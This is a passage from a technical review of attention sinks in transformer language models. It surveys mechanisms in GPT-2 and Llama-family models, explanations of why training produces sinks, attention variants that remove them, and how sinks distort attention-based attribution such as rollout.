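*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* gives the most detailed account of a single model, the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Besides its learned position vectors $p_j$, GPT-2 has a learned constant in each head, the query bias $b_Q$, which it adds to every query. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ therefore contains the term

$$\Delta_j = b_Q\cdot (x_j W_K),$$

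where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys. The term doesn't contain $i$, so it raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by the same amount for every query. It is far larger for the first position than for any other.

The first layer's feed-forward block makes $\Delta_1$ large by turning the position vector $p_1$ into a signal with extreme values in three of the 768 dimensions, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. A 2025 blog post, *the curious case of the bos token*, had already traced one such dimension to an early feed-forward block. In most later layers, the product of the query bias and the key matrix is also largest in these dimensions, so the extreme values contribute directly to $\Delta_1$.

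The researchers disrupted each part of this circuit on 300 texts of 40 tokens, a mixture of film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention from positions in the second half of each text to position 1, across all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
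| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the transformed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors instead, at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the BOS token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme dimensions | 0.367 |
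| Zero the key weights for three random dimensions | 0.563 |

If these positions spread their attention evenly, position 1 would receive about 0.034. Swapping the transformed signals therefore removes position 1's advantage completely. Swapping the raw vectors after the first feed-forward block has run changes almost nothing, so later layers must rely on the transformed signal.

The evidence for the query bias and the key weights is less complete. Position 1 keeps 45% of its original attention without the bias and 65% without the three sets of key weights. Other components must therefore contribute, but the paper does not identify them. Skipping every feed-forward block is also a crude test because it disables much more than the first-layer transformation.

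The circuit can't be universal, because many models with strong sinks have no query bias or position vectors. The paper suggests that such models could have a substitute, such as a part of the query matrix that adds a nearly constant component to every query.

### The BOS token or the first position?

In GPT-2, the first position produces the sink, since erasing the BOS token's own vector leaves the sink intact. In models that encode position with rotations, either the BOS token or the first position can produce a sink.

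*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* separated the BOS token from the first position by swapping it with the token at position 16, so that the text began with an ordinary token.

| Model | Position 1, normal order | Position 1, after swap | Position 16, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.9321 | 0.9178 | 0.7597 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.9879 | 0.8856 | 0.4312 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9833 | 0.1675 | 0.6376 |

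*Sink rates on texts of 64 tokens. Before the swap, the rate at position 16 was close to zero in all three models.*

When the BOS token was moved to position 16 in Llama-2-7B, it became a sink there, and the first position remained almost as strong a sink as before. The shares of heads that gave each position more than 0.3 of their attention on average add up to 1.68, so at least two thirds of the heads must have done so for both positions. In Mistral, most of the sink moved with the BOS token.

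Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token and found the same contrast. The sink rate fell from 87.45% to 1.87% in Mistral-7B, but only from 93.69% to 89.40% in Llama-3.1-8B. The drop in Llama was confined to the first two layers. From the third layer on, the rate was 95.39% with the BOS token and 95.35% without it. This fits the earlier account that a model takes about two layers to turn an arbitrary first token into a sink.

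Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the sliding window in Mistral's attention, which hides the first token from later positions in long texts. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training models that differed only in the window, and the small sliding-window models of Gu and colleagues kept their first-token sink even without a BOS token. Training can also attach a sink to a particular token. When Gu and colleagues placed one fixed token at the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed on that token instead of the first.

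In another experiment, Peng and colleagues repeated the first token up to eight times and measured the model's loss on the rest of the text (a higher loss means worse predictions). When they repeated the BOS token, the loss of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 3.22 to 3.92. When they left out the BOS token and repeated the first word instead, it rose only from 3.32 to 3.66. They conclude that the state a Llama model builds from position alone is a more stable sink than the BOS token. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the model probably never saw eight BOS tokens in a row in training, while a word can occur several times in a row in ordinary text.

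### Repeated words and punctuation

Repetition can also turn words in the middle of a text into sinks. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that when a word is repeated many times in a row, the repeated tokens attract about as much attention as the first token in a text normally does.

The cause is again an unmixed attention output. Suppose a text has 10 ordinary tokens followed by 990 copies of "the", and the last copy spreads its attention evenly. It gives 99% of its attention to copies of "the", which all have the same value vector in the first layer, so the output is almost what "the" would produce alone at the first position. Yona and colleagues prove that the two outputs converge as the run gets longer. The feed-forward neurons that amplify the first token then also amplify the copies. Disabling these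 neurons in LLaMA-2 shrank the extreme vector lengths of both the BOS token and the repeated words.

Some words, such as "dust" and "bit", did not become sinks in LLaMA-2 no matter how often they occurred, and Yona and colleagues don't know why. They also note that the details of the first attention layer are specific to that model.

This result is consistent with the sink rate of zero that Gu and colleagues measured for texts made of a single repeated token. Every position in such a text develops massive activations, so attention is divided among them. If 64 identical tokens shared attention evenly, the first would receive an average of 0.07, well below the threshold of 0.3.

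Full stops and line breaks seem to reach the same state as the first token in a different way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the vectors of these tokens are unusually large after normalization in the early layers, because they align with the normalization's learned scaling. In many heads, these tokens then attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them. As with the first token, their attention output therefore contains almost nothing from other tokens.

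This explanation is incomplete. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, of the full stops and line breaks in a text, only the first has massive activations. If the process that produces them ignored the preceding text, later full stops and line breaks would have them too. Later full stops may attend partly to the earlier one, which would make their attention output a mixture. The tokens with massive activations also differ between models. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, while LLaMA2-70B and Mistral-7B also have them on various delimiter tokens and on words such as "and" and "of".

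### What the attention to a sink depends on

A sink's attention weight is poor evidence of relevance because the sink's key is nearly constant and matches a component that most queries share. Its score therefore depends little on which information in the text is useful at the current position.

The sink's attention weight can still vary a lot, because it also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Suppose the first token has a score of 6 and the other 99 tokens each have a score of 0. The first token then gets 80% of the attention. If another token matches the query well and its score rises to 7, that token gets 69% and the first token's share drops to 25%, although the first token's score hasn't changed. A high weight on a sink mainly indicates that no other token matched the query strongly. In a Llama model, replacing the first word with almost any other would probably barely change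 either percentage.

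## Why does training produce sinks, and what do they do?

Ordinary language models develop the first-token sink during training, without anyone designing it in. Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models (about 60 million parameters) for 20,000 steps. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then kept growing, but models trained on too little data never formed one. When the researchers put a random token at the start of every training text, the sink rate rose from 18.18% to 27.03%, so informative first words are evidently not the reason models learn the sink.

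Training can produce harmless by-products as well as useful patterns, so sinks are not necessarily useful just because they are widespread. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a widespread pattern must be useful, since it comes from training and not from the design, but Gu and colleagues left open whether sinks improve a model's performance on tasks. There are three serious proposals for what a sink might do: it could let a head switch itself off, act as a bias term that the attention formula lacks, or keep the representations of different tokens from blending together.

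### Switching a head off

The no-op explanation that Clark and colleagues proposed for [SEP] in BERT may also hold for the first token in left-to-right models. Under this explanation, when a head's function doesn't apply at the current position, the head puts most of its attention on a token with a short value vector, so its output is small. For example, if ordinary projected value vectors have length 5 and the sink's has length 0.1, a head that gives the sink 95% of its attention has an output of length 0.35 at most.

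Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the BOS token otherwise. In the text they examined, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the BOS token had the shortest, so the head's output is large after an apostrophe and very small otherwise.

The type of text can also determine whether a head is a sink head. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) identifies a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that is a sink head on Wikipedia articles but not on program code from GitHub. Such heads are probably a minority, or their differences cancel out, because Gu and colleagues found similar sink rates for prose and code. Both examples are single heads that researchers picked out, so they don't show how many sink heads work this way.

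Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, turned the no-op explanation into a theorem about an artificial task. Every text starts with a BOS token that has no content. One later position $t$, chosen at random, holds a trigger token. Three dimensions of each vector mark whether the token is the BOS token, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the remaining dimensions hold random content (zero for the BOS token). The correct output is

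$$y_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{t-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{t} x_k & \text{if } i = t,\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so the model must average the tokens up to and including the trigger when it reaches the trigger, and write nothing everywhere else.

The first two positions show why a softmax head needs a sink here. The BOS token at position 1 attends only to itself and must output zero, so its value vector has to be close to zero. An ordinary token at position 2 divides its attention between the BOS token and itself, so its output is close to zero only if it gives itself very little weight or its own value vector is also close to zero. But the same token could come just before a trigger in another text, where the head would need its content for the average, so only a few of the possible tokens can have value vectors close to zero. Any other ordinary token at position 2 must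 therefore give almost all its attention to the BOS token.

Ran-Milo extends this to every non-trigger position. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, a single-layer model with low enough error gives the BOS token at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention at all of these positions, in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of texts. For deeper models, the result guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some non-trigger position, without specifying which layer or position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head in the last layer gave the BOS token almost no attention, while others had strong sinks.

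A single layer can solve the task exactly with no attention to the BOS token if it uses ReLU attention instead of softmax. ReLU attention turns every negative score into a weight of zero, and its weights need not sum to 1. Ran-Milo also trained models with ReLU attention and found no sinks.

How far the theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions. The theoretical model has no feed-forward blocks or residual connections, and the error is the worst case over all possible texts, which is a strict standard. A real head might need only an output that is usually small, which it could produce in a long text by spreading its attention evenly. The average of 1,000 value vectors that point in unrelated directions is only about 3% as long as one of them. Real value vectors share some direction, so averaging them shrinks the output less than this, but the theorem doesn't rule out averaging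 for a head that tolerates small errors.

### A missing bias term

Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias, meaning a fixed key that competes with the real tokens for attention and contributes nothing to the output. They tested this by giving each head such a key, $k^*$, with a value vector of zero. The weight on a real token becomes

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\exp(q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d_h}) + \sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d_h})}.$$

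The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1, and $k^*$ sets a threshold. Suppose $k^*$ has a score of 7 and 100 real tokens each have a score of 0. The real tokens together get 8% of the attention. If one of them matches the query and its score rises to 9, the real tokens' combined share increases to 88%.

The experimenters compared this change with several related ones, training a new model for each.

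| Addition to the model | Sink rate, addition | Sink rate, first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learnable token before every text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learnable key and value in each head | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learnable key with a value of zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learnable value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

*Results from Gu and colleagues for models with about 60 million parameters.*

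Whenever a model had an extra key, the sink moved to it and the first token stopped being one. An extra value vector made no difference. In these models, then, the first token is a sink only because there is no extra key to serve as one. The extra key also became a sink in about four times as many heads as the first token had, so small models evidently use an easy way to turn a head off when they have one. The loss barely changed, though, so they gain almost nothing from it.

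A second experiment supports the no-op explanation. Gu and colleagues fixed the extra value vector at various lengths instead of zero. The sink rate on the extra key was still 70.03% at length 1, but fell to 44.43% at length 5 and 1.51% at length 20, where the first token's rate climbed back to 25.88%. The models largely stopped using the extra key as a sink when attending to it added a large vector to the output.

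The key-bias account doesn't explain why heads have surplus attention. It also doesn't imply that one can remove the sink from a finished model. Removing the learned token or biases after training did not restore the first-token sink, and performance dropped significantly.

### Slowing the mixing of tokens

Attention replaces part of each token's representation with a blend of others, and a deep model does this dozens of times. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this to stirring dollops of paint, which form swirls at first and end up as a single colour. No softmax weight is exactly zero, so every layer does some mixing, although residual connections slow this by preserving each token's old vector.

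Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect against over-mixing. They measure mixing by how much the final vector at position $j$ changes when the input vector at position $i$ changes slightly, and show that, for a model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads,

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{i \to j} \bar a^{(L)}_{j,k_{L-1}} \cdots\, \bar a^{(2)}_{k_2,k_1}\, \bar a^{(1)}_{k_1,i}.$$

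The sum runs over every path by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$, one step per layer. Each factor $\bar a$ is the attention weight for that step, summed over heads, plus $1/H$ if the step stays at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change.

Position 1 never attends to later tokens, so no path from a later token can pass through it, and attention to the first token adds nothing to the sum. If a head gives the first token 80% of its attention, only 20% can carry changes from other tokens, and two such steps in a row carry at most 4%. A sink at position 500 would be less effective because its vector can contain information from the 499 tokens before it.

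The formula is only an upper limit, and it treats the attention weights as fixed even though changing a token would also change them. It suggests where to look for evidence but doesn't show that trained models would over-mix without sinks.

One prediction is that longer training contexts produce stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the context length. The sink was almost absent in models trained with 128-token contexts and much stronger in those trained with longer ones. Too few first tokens in training can't explain the weak sink at short contexts, because cutting the same amount of text into shorter pieces produces more first tokens. All the models reached similar losses.

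Larger models should also have stronger sinks. With a strict threshold of 0.8, the sink rate in Llama 3.1 was 45.97% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 73.49% for the 70-billion and 78.29% for the 405-billion. These models have 32, 80 and 126 layers, but they also differ in width and number of heads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth. With a lower threshold, Gu and colleagues found no such trend in most model families.

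Barbero and colleagues also report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the BOS token in the largest Llama, citing the same analysis. But the 78.29% in that analysis is a share of heads, which is compatible with an average attention share anywhere from about 63% to 96%.

### The one-word edit in Gemma 7B

The most direct test of the over-mixing explanation measures how far a small change spreads. Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare, then changed "greatest" to "best" in the phrase "the greatest writer in the English language". The edit keeps the number of tokens the same, so they could compare every position directly. They recorded how much the vectors changed at each position and layer, then repeated the comparison without the BOS token. Without it, the edit changed the vectors much more, and the attention maps of the heads they inspected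 became much smoother.

The over-mixing explanation predicts this result, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one pair of prompts and is reported only as a pair of heat maps, with no summary number. A more serious problem is that removing the BOS token may break the model. The same researchers trained a small model that always had a BOS token at position 1. When they left the token out at test time, the sink rate fell from 90.84% to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. At that loss, the model gives the correct next token, on average, less than a hundredth of the probability it gave before. The vectors in a broken model could change sharply after an edit for reasons that have little to do with normal mixing.

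A fairer version of the test would use another of their models, trained with a BOS token at the start of each document and with attention limited to tokens in the same document. Leaving out the BOS token lowered this model's sink rate from 83.33% to 50.24% but raised its loss only from 2.67 to 2.68. Running the edit test on this model would show whether a weaker sink lets changes spread further while the model still works.

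The small models also show that a low loss doesn't require a particular amount of sink attention. A model trained with the same within-document attention but no BOS token had a sink rate of 28.23%. A fourth, with a BOS token fixed at position 1, had a sink rate of 90.56%. Both had a loss of 2.67. If strong sinks were essential to prevent over-mixing, the model with fewer of them would probably have done worse. Perhaps strong sinks are only needed in larger models, where more layers allow more mixing.

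### Models that can do without a sink

If heads use sinks because softmax gives them no other way to output almost nothing, then another way of doing so should make sinks unnecessary. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score to a weight between 0 and 1 without regard to the other tokens. A head can then give every token a weight near zero. The sink rate fell from 18.18% to 0.44%, and the loss improved slightly, from 3.73 to 3.70. (To compute a comparable sink rate, the researchers divided each weight by the sum of all the weights.)

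They also trained a model that divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, as softmax does, and its sink rate was 30.24%. Forcing non-negative weights to sum to 1 therefore apparently causes the sink, and the exponential in softmax does not. The effect persisted in models with a billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.11% with softmax and 2.46% with the unnormalised sigmoid. The sigmoid model had a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07).

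Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, kept softmax and put a gate after it. The gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position:

$$o_i' = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_\theta).$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's output before the projection $W_O$, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is near zero, the head contributes almost nothing at that position, whichever tokens it attends to. The first token received 46.7% of the attention without gates and 4.8% with them, averaged over heads and layers. In layer 21, its share dropped from 83% to 4%.

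The gate variants are more informative than the main result. Qiu and colleagues trained each variant on 400 billion tokens, using models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active per token.

| Gate | First-token attention | Average gate value | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | – | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each dimension of each head | 4.8% | 0.116 | 94 | 5.761 |
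| One gate per head | 7.3% | 0.172 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1% | 0.271 | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 0.221 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 0.335 | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 0.653 | 892 | 5.900 |

*Largest activations are averages over layers. Perplexity is a measure of prediction error, so lower is better.*

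A gate that can at most halve the output barely reduces the sink, so the sink goes away only when a head has another way to switch off. Each head must also be able to switch off independently of the others, at some positions but not others. Gates shared by all heads can't switch off one head and leave another on. A gate that ignores the input can't vary by position, and a gate on the value vectors depends on the attended token instead of the current one. With these three kinds of gate, the first token still receives between 29.7% and 36.4% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues say that value gates don't reduce the first token's share at all, but in their figures it falls by more than a third.

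The value gate also removes most of the massive activations but leaves a substantial sink. This agrees with evidence from ungated models that a sink can exist without massive activations.

These experiments don't show that sinks harm a model. Gated models make better predictions, but Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate's non-linearity, which makes each head more expressive. On RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks, two models with 1.7 billion parameters scored almost the same (79.50 without gates, 79.77 with them) at 32,000 tokens, the longest texts they had trained on. When the researchers changed the position encoding to extend both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, the ungated model scored 31.65 and the gated one 58.82. They suspect that the sink adapts poorly to this change but have no firm explanation.

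### Which explanations are compatible

The no-op, key-bias and over-mixing explanations mostly describe different aspects of the same thing. A head uses a key bias to perform a no-op at one position, and the result across the whole network is less mixing. For example, a head that switches off at position 300 copies nothing from other tokens into that position, so it can't contribute to over-mixing there.

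The training experiments don't distinguish between the no-op and over-mixing explanations, since a sigmoid or a gate would let a model limit mixing as well as switch off a head. But over-mixing can't fully explain sinks, because a model could in principle mix less by shrinking the output matrix $W_O$ of every head, which needs no sink. A sink is useful because it lets a head pass on information at one position and not at the next. The gate variants support this, because the only gates that come close to removing the sink are those that let each head switch off separately at each position.

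The no-op explanation accounts less well for the effect of context length. Heads processing 128-token texts must also often have nothing to retrieve, yet the models trained on such texts had almost no sinks. Over-mixing explains this more naturally, because each position in a longer text has more tokens to blend. The two explanations can be combined if switching a head off matters more when there is more irrelevant text, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

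Ran-Milo presents the theorem as an alternative to the view that sinks are a side effect of how we train models. This is convincing for the trigger task, but in language models the number of sink heads varies widely with the training set-up, even at the same loss. A softmax model may need some way to produce a no-op, while its training determines how many heads use a sink for this and which token becomes the sink.

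### Are sink heads idle?

If a head spends nearly all its attention on the BOS token, removing the head should make little difference. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested this in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They scored each head by its average attention to the BOS token, then disabled one head at a time by setting its part of $W_O$ to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Disabling a high-scoring head left accuracy close to the original in all three models. Disabling low-scoring heads had more varied effects and sometimes clearly lowered accuracy.

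The result is strongest in the deeper layers, where the high-scoring heads are concentrated. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, disabling some heads reduced accuracy even though BOS attention there was high. Removing a single head is also a weak test in a model with 1,024 heads, because other heads can often compensate.

Removing many heads at once is a stronger test. Sok and colleagues removed the heads with the highest BOS scores, except in the first and last layers, and measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tasks. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, accuracy fell from 0.648 to 0.641 in Gemma-3-4B and from 0.649 to 0.643 in Qwen3-4B. At 25%, it fell from 0.716 to 0.694 in Gemma-3-12B and from 0.673 to 0.631 in Llama-3.1-8B. In each case, accuracy was higher than with two standard methods that use the size of the weights and activations to choose what to remove.

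Removing the heads did, however, raise Llama's perplexity on ordinary text from 7.71 to 20.55. One of the standard methods raised it only to 10.75, although its accuracy on the multiple-choice tasks was lower. So the removed heads were doing something, even if it mattered little for multiple-choice questions. The no-op explanation suggests that a head that is dormant on exam questions may be active on other text, like the Llama 2 head that switches on for program code. Someone who ranks heads by their BOS attention on MMLU would remove such a head as redundant.

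The result also does not mean that a model can do without the BOS token. Disabling a sink head removes an output that was already small, but deleting the token makes every sink head attend to other tokens, which usually have longer value vectors. This probably explains much of the damage that deleting the token does to models that always had one in training.

### Can the first token carry information?

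In a standard left-to-right model, the vector at the first position can't contain anything about the text that follows. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) try to change this in *BOS Summary*. They reasoned that the BOS token would be a convenient place to store a summary of the prompt, since later positions attend to it so heavily.

One method edits the attention mask in a single layer while the model reads the prompt. In that layer, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token can attend to every token of the prompt, including image tokens. All other positions keep the usual mask, and the model generates its answer normally. From the next layer on, any position that attends to the BOS token receives a blend of information from the whole prompt.

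Zhu and colleagues tested this on four models that process both images and text, using four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than when the unmodified model was asked to reason step by step. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, it rose from 77.26% to 78.62%. These gains are about as large as the standard deviations reported for the averages. They also mention an earlier method that lets sink tokens attend to later ones. In that method, this step alone brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

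The modest improvement suggests that later positions can use what the BOS token carries. It is not evidence that the token normally carries a summary, because the experimenters put the summary there. The edit also weakened the sink and moved attention back to the prompt's words and image patches. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from the redistributed attention rather than the stored information, and we can't tell from the accuracy figures how much each contributed.

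An unmodified BOS token can still affect the output, since even a short value vector may push many heads in a consistent direction. That push can depend on the prompt only through how much attention each position gives to the token. But the causal mask lets a later sink, such as a comma at position 2,768, attend to everything before it, so its vector could hold information about the preceding text.

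## How do sinks distort scores computed from attention weights?

A score computed from attention weights includes the attention that goes to the sink, unless someone removes it. A toy head shows what this does to a ranking. Suppose a prompt consists of the BOS token and three words, "The", "capital" and "France", and the model is about to predict "Paris". At the last position, one head has these weights:

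| Token | Attention weight | Relative to the largest weight | Share of the attention to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.70 | 1.00 | – |
| The | 0.05 | 0.07 | 17% |
| capital | 0.10 | 0.14 | 33% |
| France | 0.15 | 0.21 | 50% |

The BOS token ranks first, with nearly five times the weight of "France", although it is the same in every prompt and contains no information about which country the text is about. A heat map that scales its colours to the largest weight would show all three words as faint, and a tool that highlights every token above 0.2 would highlight none of them.

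Within a single head, the sink takes the top rank and shrinks the weights of the three words, but it doesn't change their order. In a softmax, the ratio of two weights depends only on the scores of those two tokens, so "France" would have 1.5 times the weight of "capital" with or without a sink.

### Comparing weights across heads and prompts

The shrinking matters when someone compares weights from different heads, prompts or models. A weight of 0.10 is half of the non-sink attention when the sink's weight is 0.80, but only a fifth when the sink's weight is 0.50. Different weights can also be the same share of the non-sink attention. Suppose "France" has a weight of 0.15 in one prompt, where the sink's weight is 0.70, and 0.10 in another, where the sink's weight is 0.80. "France" gets half of the non-sink attention in both prompts, but its lower weight makes it seem less relevant in the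 second.

Averaging over heads can even change how the words rank. Suppose head A gives the sink 0.90, "France" 0.08 and "capital" 0.02, while head B gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The average weight is 0.19 for "France" and 0.26 for "capital". Dividing each head's weights by its non-sink total before averaging gives 0.59 for "France" and 0.41 for "capital". It isn't obvious which ranking is right. The plain average gives head A little influence, which is appropriate if the head is performing a no-op but understates "France" if the head's small output matters to later layers.

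Averaged attention can fail to rank tokens well even when the first token isn't a candidate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had models answer questions about a passage and ranked only the passage's tokens. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game, and the average over all heads gave the highest score to a token they describe as "seemingly arbitrary". Across four datasets, averaged attention predicted the effects of ablations poorly for this model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences between heads, some of which attend to the relevant numbers and others to unrelated parts of the passage. Sinks on delimiter tokens may also have contributed, but the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

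### The effect of causal masking

In a left-to-right model, the first token would receive the most attention even if no head had a sink. Suppose position $i$ spreads its attention evenly, so that each token it can see gets $1/i$. The summed received attention of token $j$ in a text of $T$ tokens is then

$$\sum_{i=j}^{T} \frac{1}{i}.$$

The second column below shows the resulting values for a text of 1,000 tokens. The last column shows the sums if every later position instead gives the first token 0.70 of its attention and spreads the other 0.30 evenly.

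| Token | Even attention, summed | Even attention, averaged | With a sink of 0.70, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.49 | 0.0075 | 700 |
| 2 | 6.49 | 0.0065 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.31 | 0.0026 | 0.70 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 0.0014 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 |

If each position in a 1,000-token sequence spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first token still scores almost 11 times as high as token 500. A factor of 2 arises because all 1,000 positions can attend to the first token, while only 501 can attend to token 500. The rest comes from the earliest positions, where attention is split among so few tokens that each gets a large weight. At position 1, the first token gets a weight of 1, and at position 2, each of the two available tokens gets 0.5.

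Averaging over positions, as Gu and colleagues do for the sink rate, corrects only the first of these effects, and the first token still scores 5.4 times as high as token 500. *Evict3R* (2025), a method for models that reconstruct 3D scenes from video, argues that accumulated attention needs two corrections, one for how long a token has been available and one for how many tokens each position can attend to. One way to make both is to multiply each weight by the number of tokens available to the position it comes from, then average over positions. If attention is spread evenly, every token then scores 1.

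*AhaKV* (2025) proves a more general version of the result. If all the tokens a position can see have the same expected weight, the expected sum falls steadily from the first token to the last. To correct this, the paper sums only the last $r$ rows of the attention matrix, so that every token before the last $r$ has the same number of terms in its sum.

The mask can also make ordinary tokens look like sinks. With the summed-attention criterion that Su and colleagues describe, a threshold of 5 times the average would flag the first seven tokens of this text as sinks, although attention is perfectly even. The sink rates in the earlier sections avoid this problem because even attention over 64 tokens stays far below their threshold.

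A real sink distorts the scores much more than the mask does, as the last column of the table shows, and correcting for one doesn't correct for the other. If the first token is deleted from the ranking, token 2 still scores almost 11 times as high as token 500. Applying both of the corrections in *Evict3R* but keeping the first token gives that token a score of about 350 and every other token about 0.3.

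### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the information that each layer mixes between positions back to the input tokens. For each layer $l$, they average the attention matrices of all heads to get $W^{(l)}$, then add the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection. They give the two parts equal weight and multiply the results:

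$$A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde A = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}.$$

Each entry of $\tilde A$ sums over all paths from one input token to one final position, as in the over-mixing formula of Barbero and colleagues. Each row still adds up to 1, so one can read its entries as the input tokens' shares of the final vector.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had one of 0.71. The improvement was much smaller in a DistilBERT model trained to classify film reviews, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

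Neither model had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would be biased toward the first tokens in a left-to-right model, and that users should first normalise for how many tokens each position can attend to.

A sink makes this bias much worse because rollout multiplies it across layers. Suppose every later position gives the first token 0.70 in each layer. Since the residual connection counts for half, each layer moves 0.35 of a position's mass to the first token and leaves 0.65 elsewhere. The first token attends only to itself, so mass that reaches it never leaves. After 12 layers, the share that is still off the first token is

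$$0.65^{12} \approx 0.006,$$

or 0.6%. After 32 layers, it is about one part in a million. Even a sink that takes only 0.30 of the attention leaves just 14% of the mass for all other tokens after 12 layers.

Rollout would concentrate on the first token to some extent even without a sink. With even attention over 1,000 tokens and the same equal weighting, 12 layers of rollout assign about 30% of the last position's mass to the first token and more than 90% to the first tenth of the text. The last position gives the first token only 0.1% of its attention in any single layer, so nearly all of the 30% comes from multiplying causal attention matrices. The sink raises the first token's share to 99.4%.

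Several theoretical papers study how the mask favours early tokens as depth increases. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that in multi-layer causal attention, each token's context converges exponentially toward the first token, regardless of content. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives an exact formula for even attention without residual connections. If $x$ is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end, its influence on the last position after $H$ layers has the density

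$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

For one layer this equals 1 at every position, so none has an advantage. According to the formula, the first tenth of the text has 10% of the influence after one layer, 33% after two and 80% after four.

The paper overstates the case when it calls this the true origin of attention sinks. In its model, every attention weight from position $i$ is still $1/i$, so no token receives more than another. The formula describes influence that builds up over layers, whereas a sink is a high weight within a single head. Sinks also appear only during training, although the mask is there from the start. The mask may make the first token a convenient place for a sink, but it doesn't produce the weights of 0.5 or more that trained models have.

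Another weakness of rollout is that it weights attention and the residual connection equally, although the residual connection can matter more in some layers than in others. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) adapts the weighting to each layer and compares the resulting position profiles with the measured influence of input tokens. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the average discrepancy by about 85% compared with both rollout with a fixed residual weight and rollout without one. The result concerns how influence varies with position, so it doesn't show that the adapted version ranks individual words correctly.

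Rollout also treats an attention weight as a measure of how much information moves. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) objects that attention-based methods, including rollout, reveal only the routing inside a model and not a token's influence on the prediction. This problem is especially serious for a sink, because its value vector is often so short that a path with a large weight can carry very little information. A rollout score of 99.4% for the first token therefore means that nearly all the paths lead to that token, but it is not evidence that the prediction depends on it.

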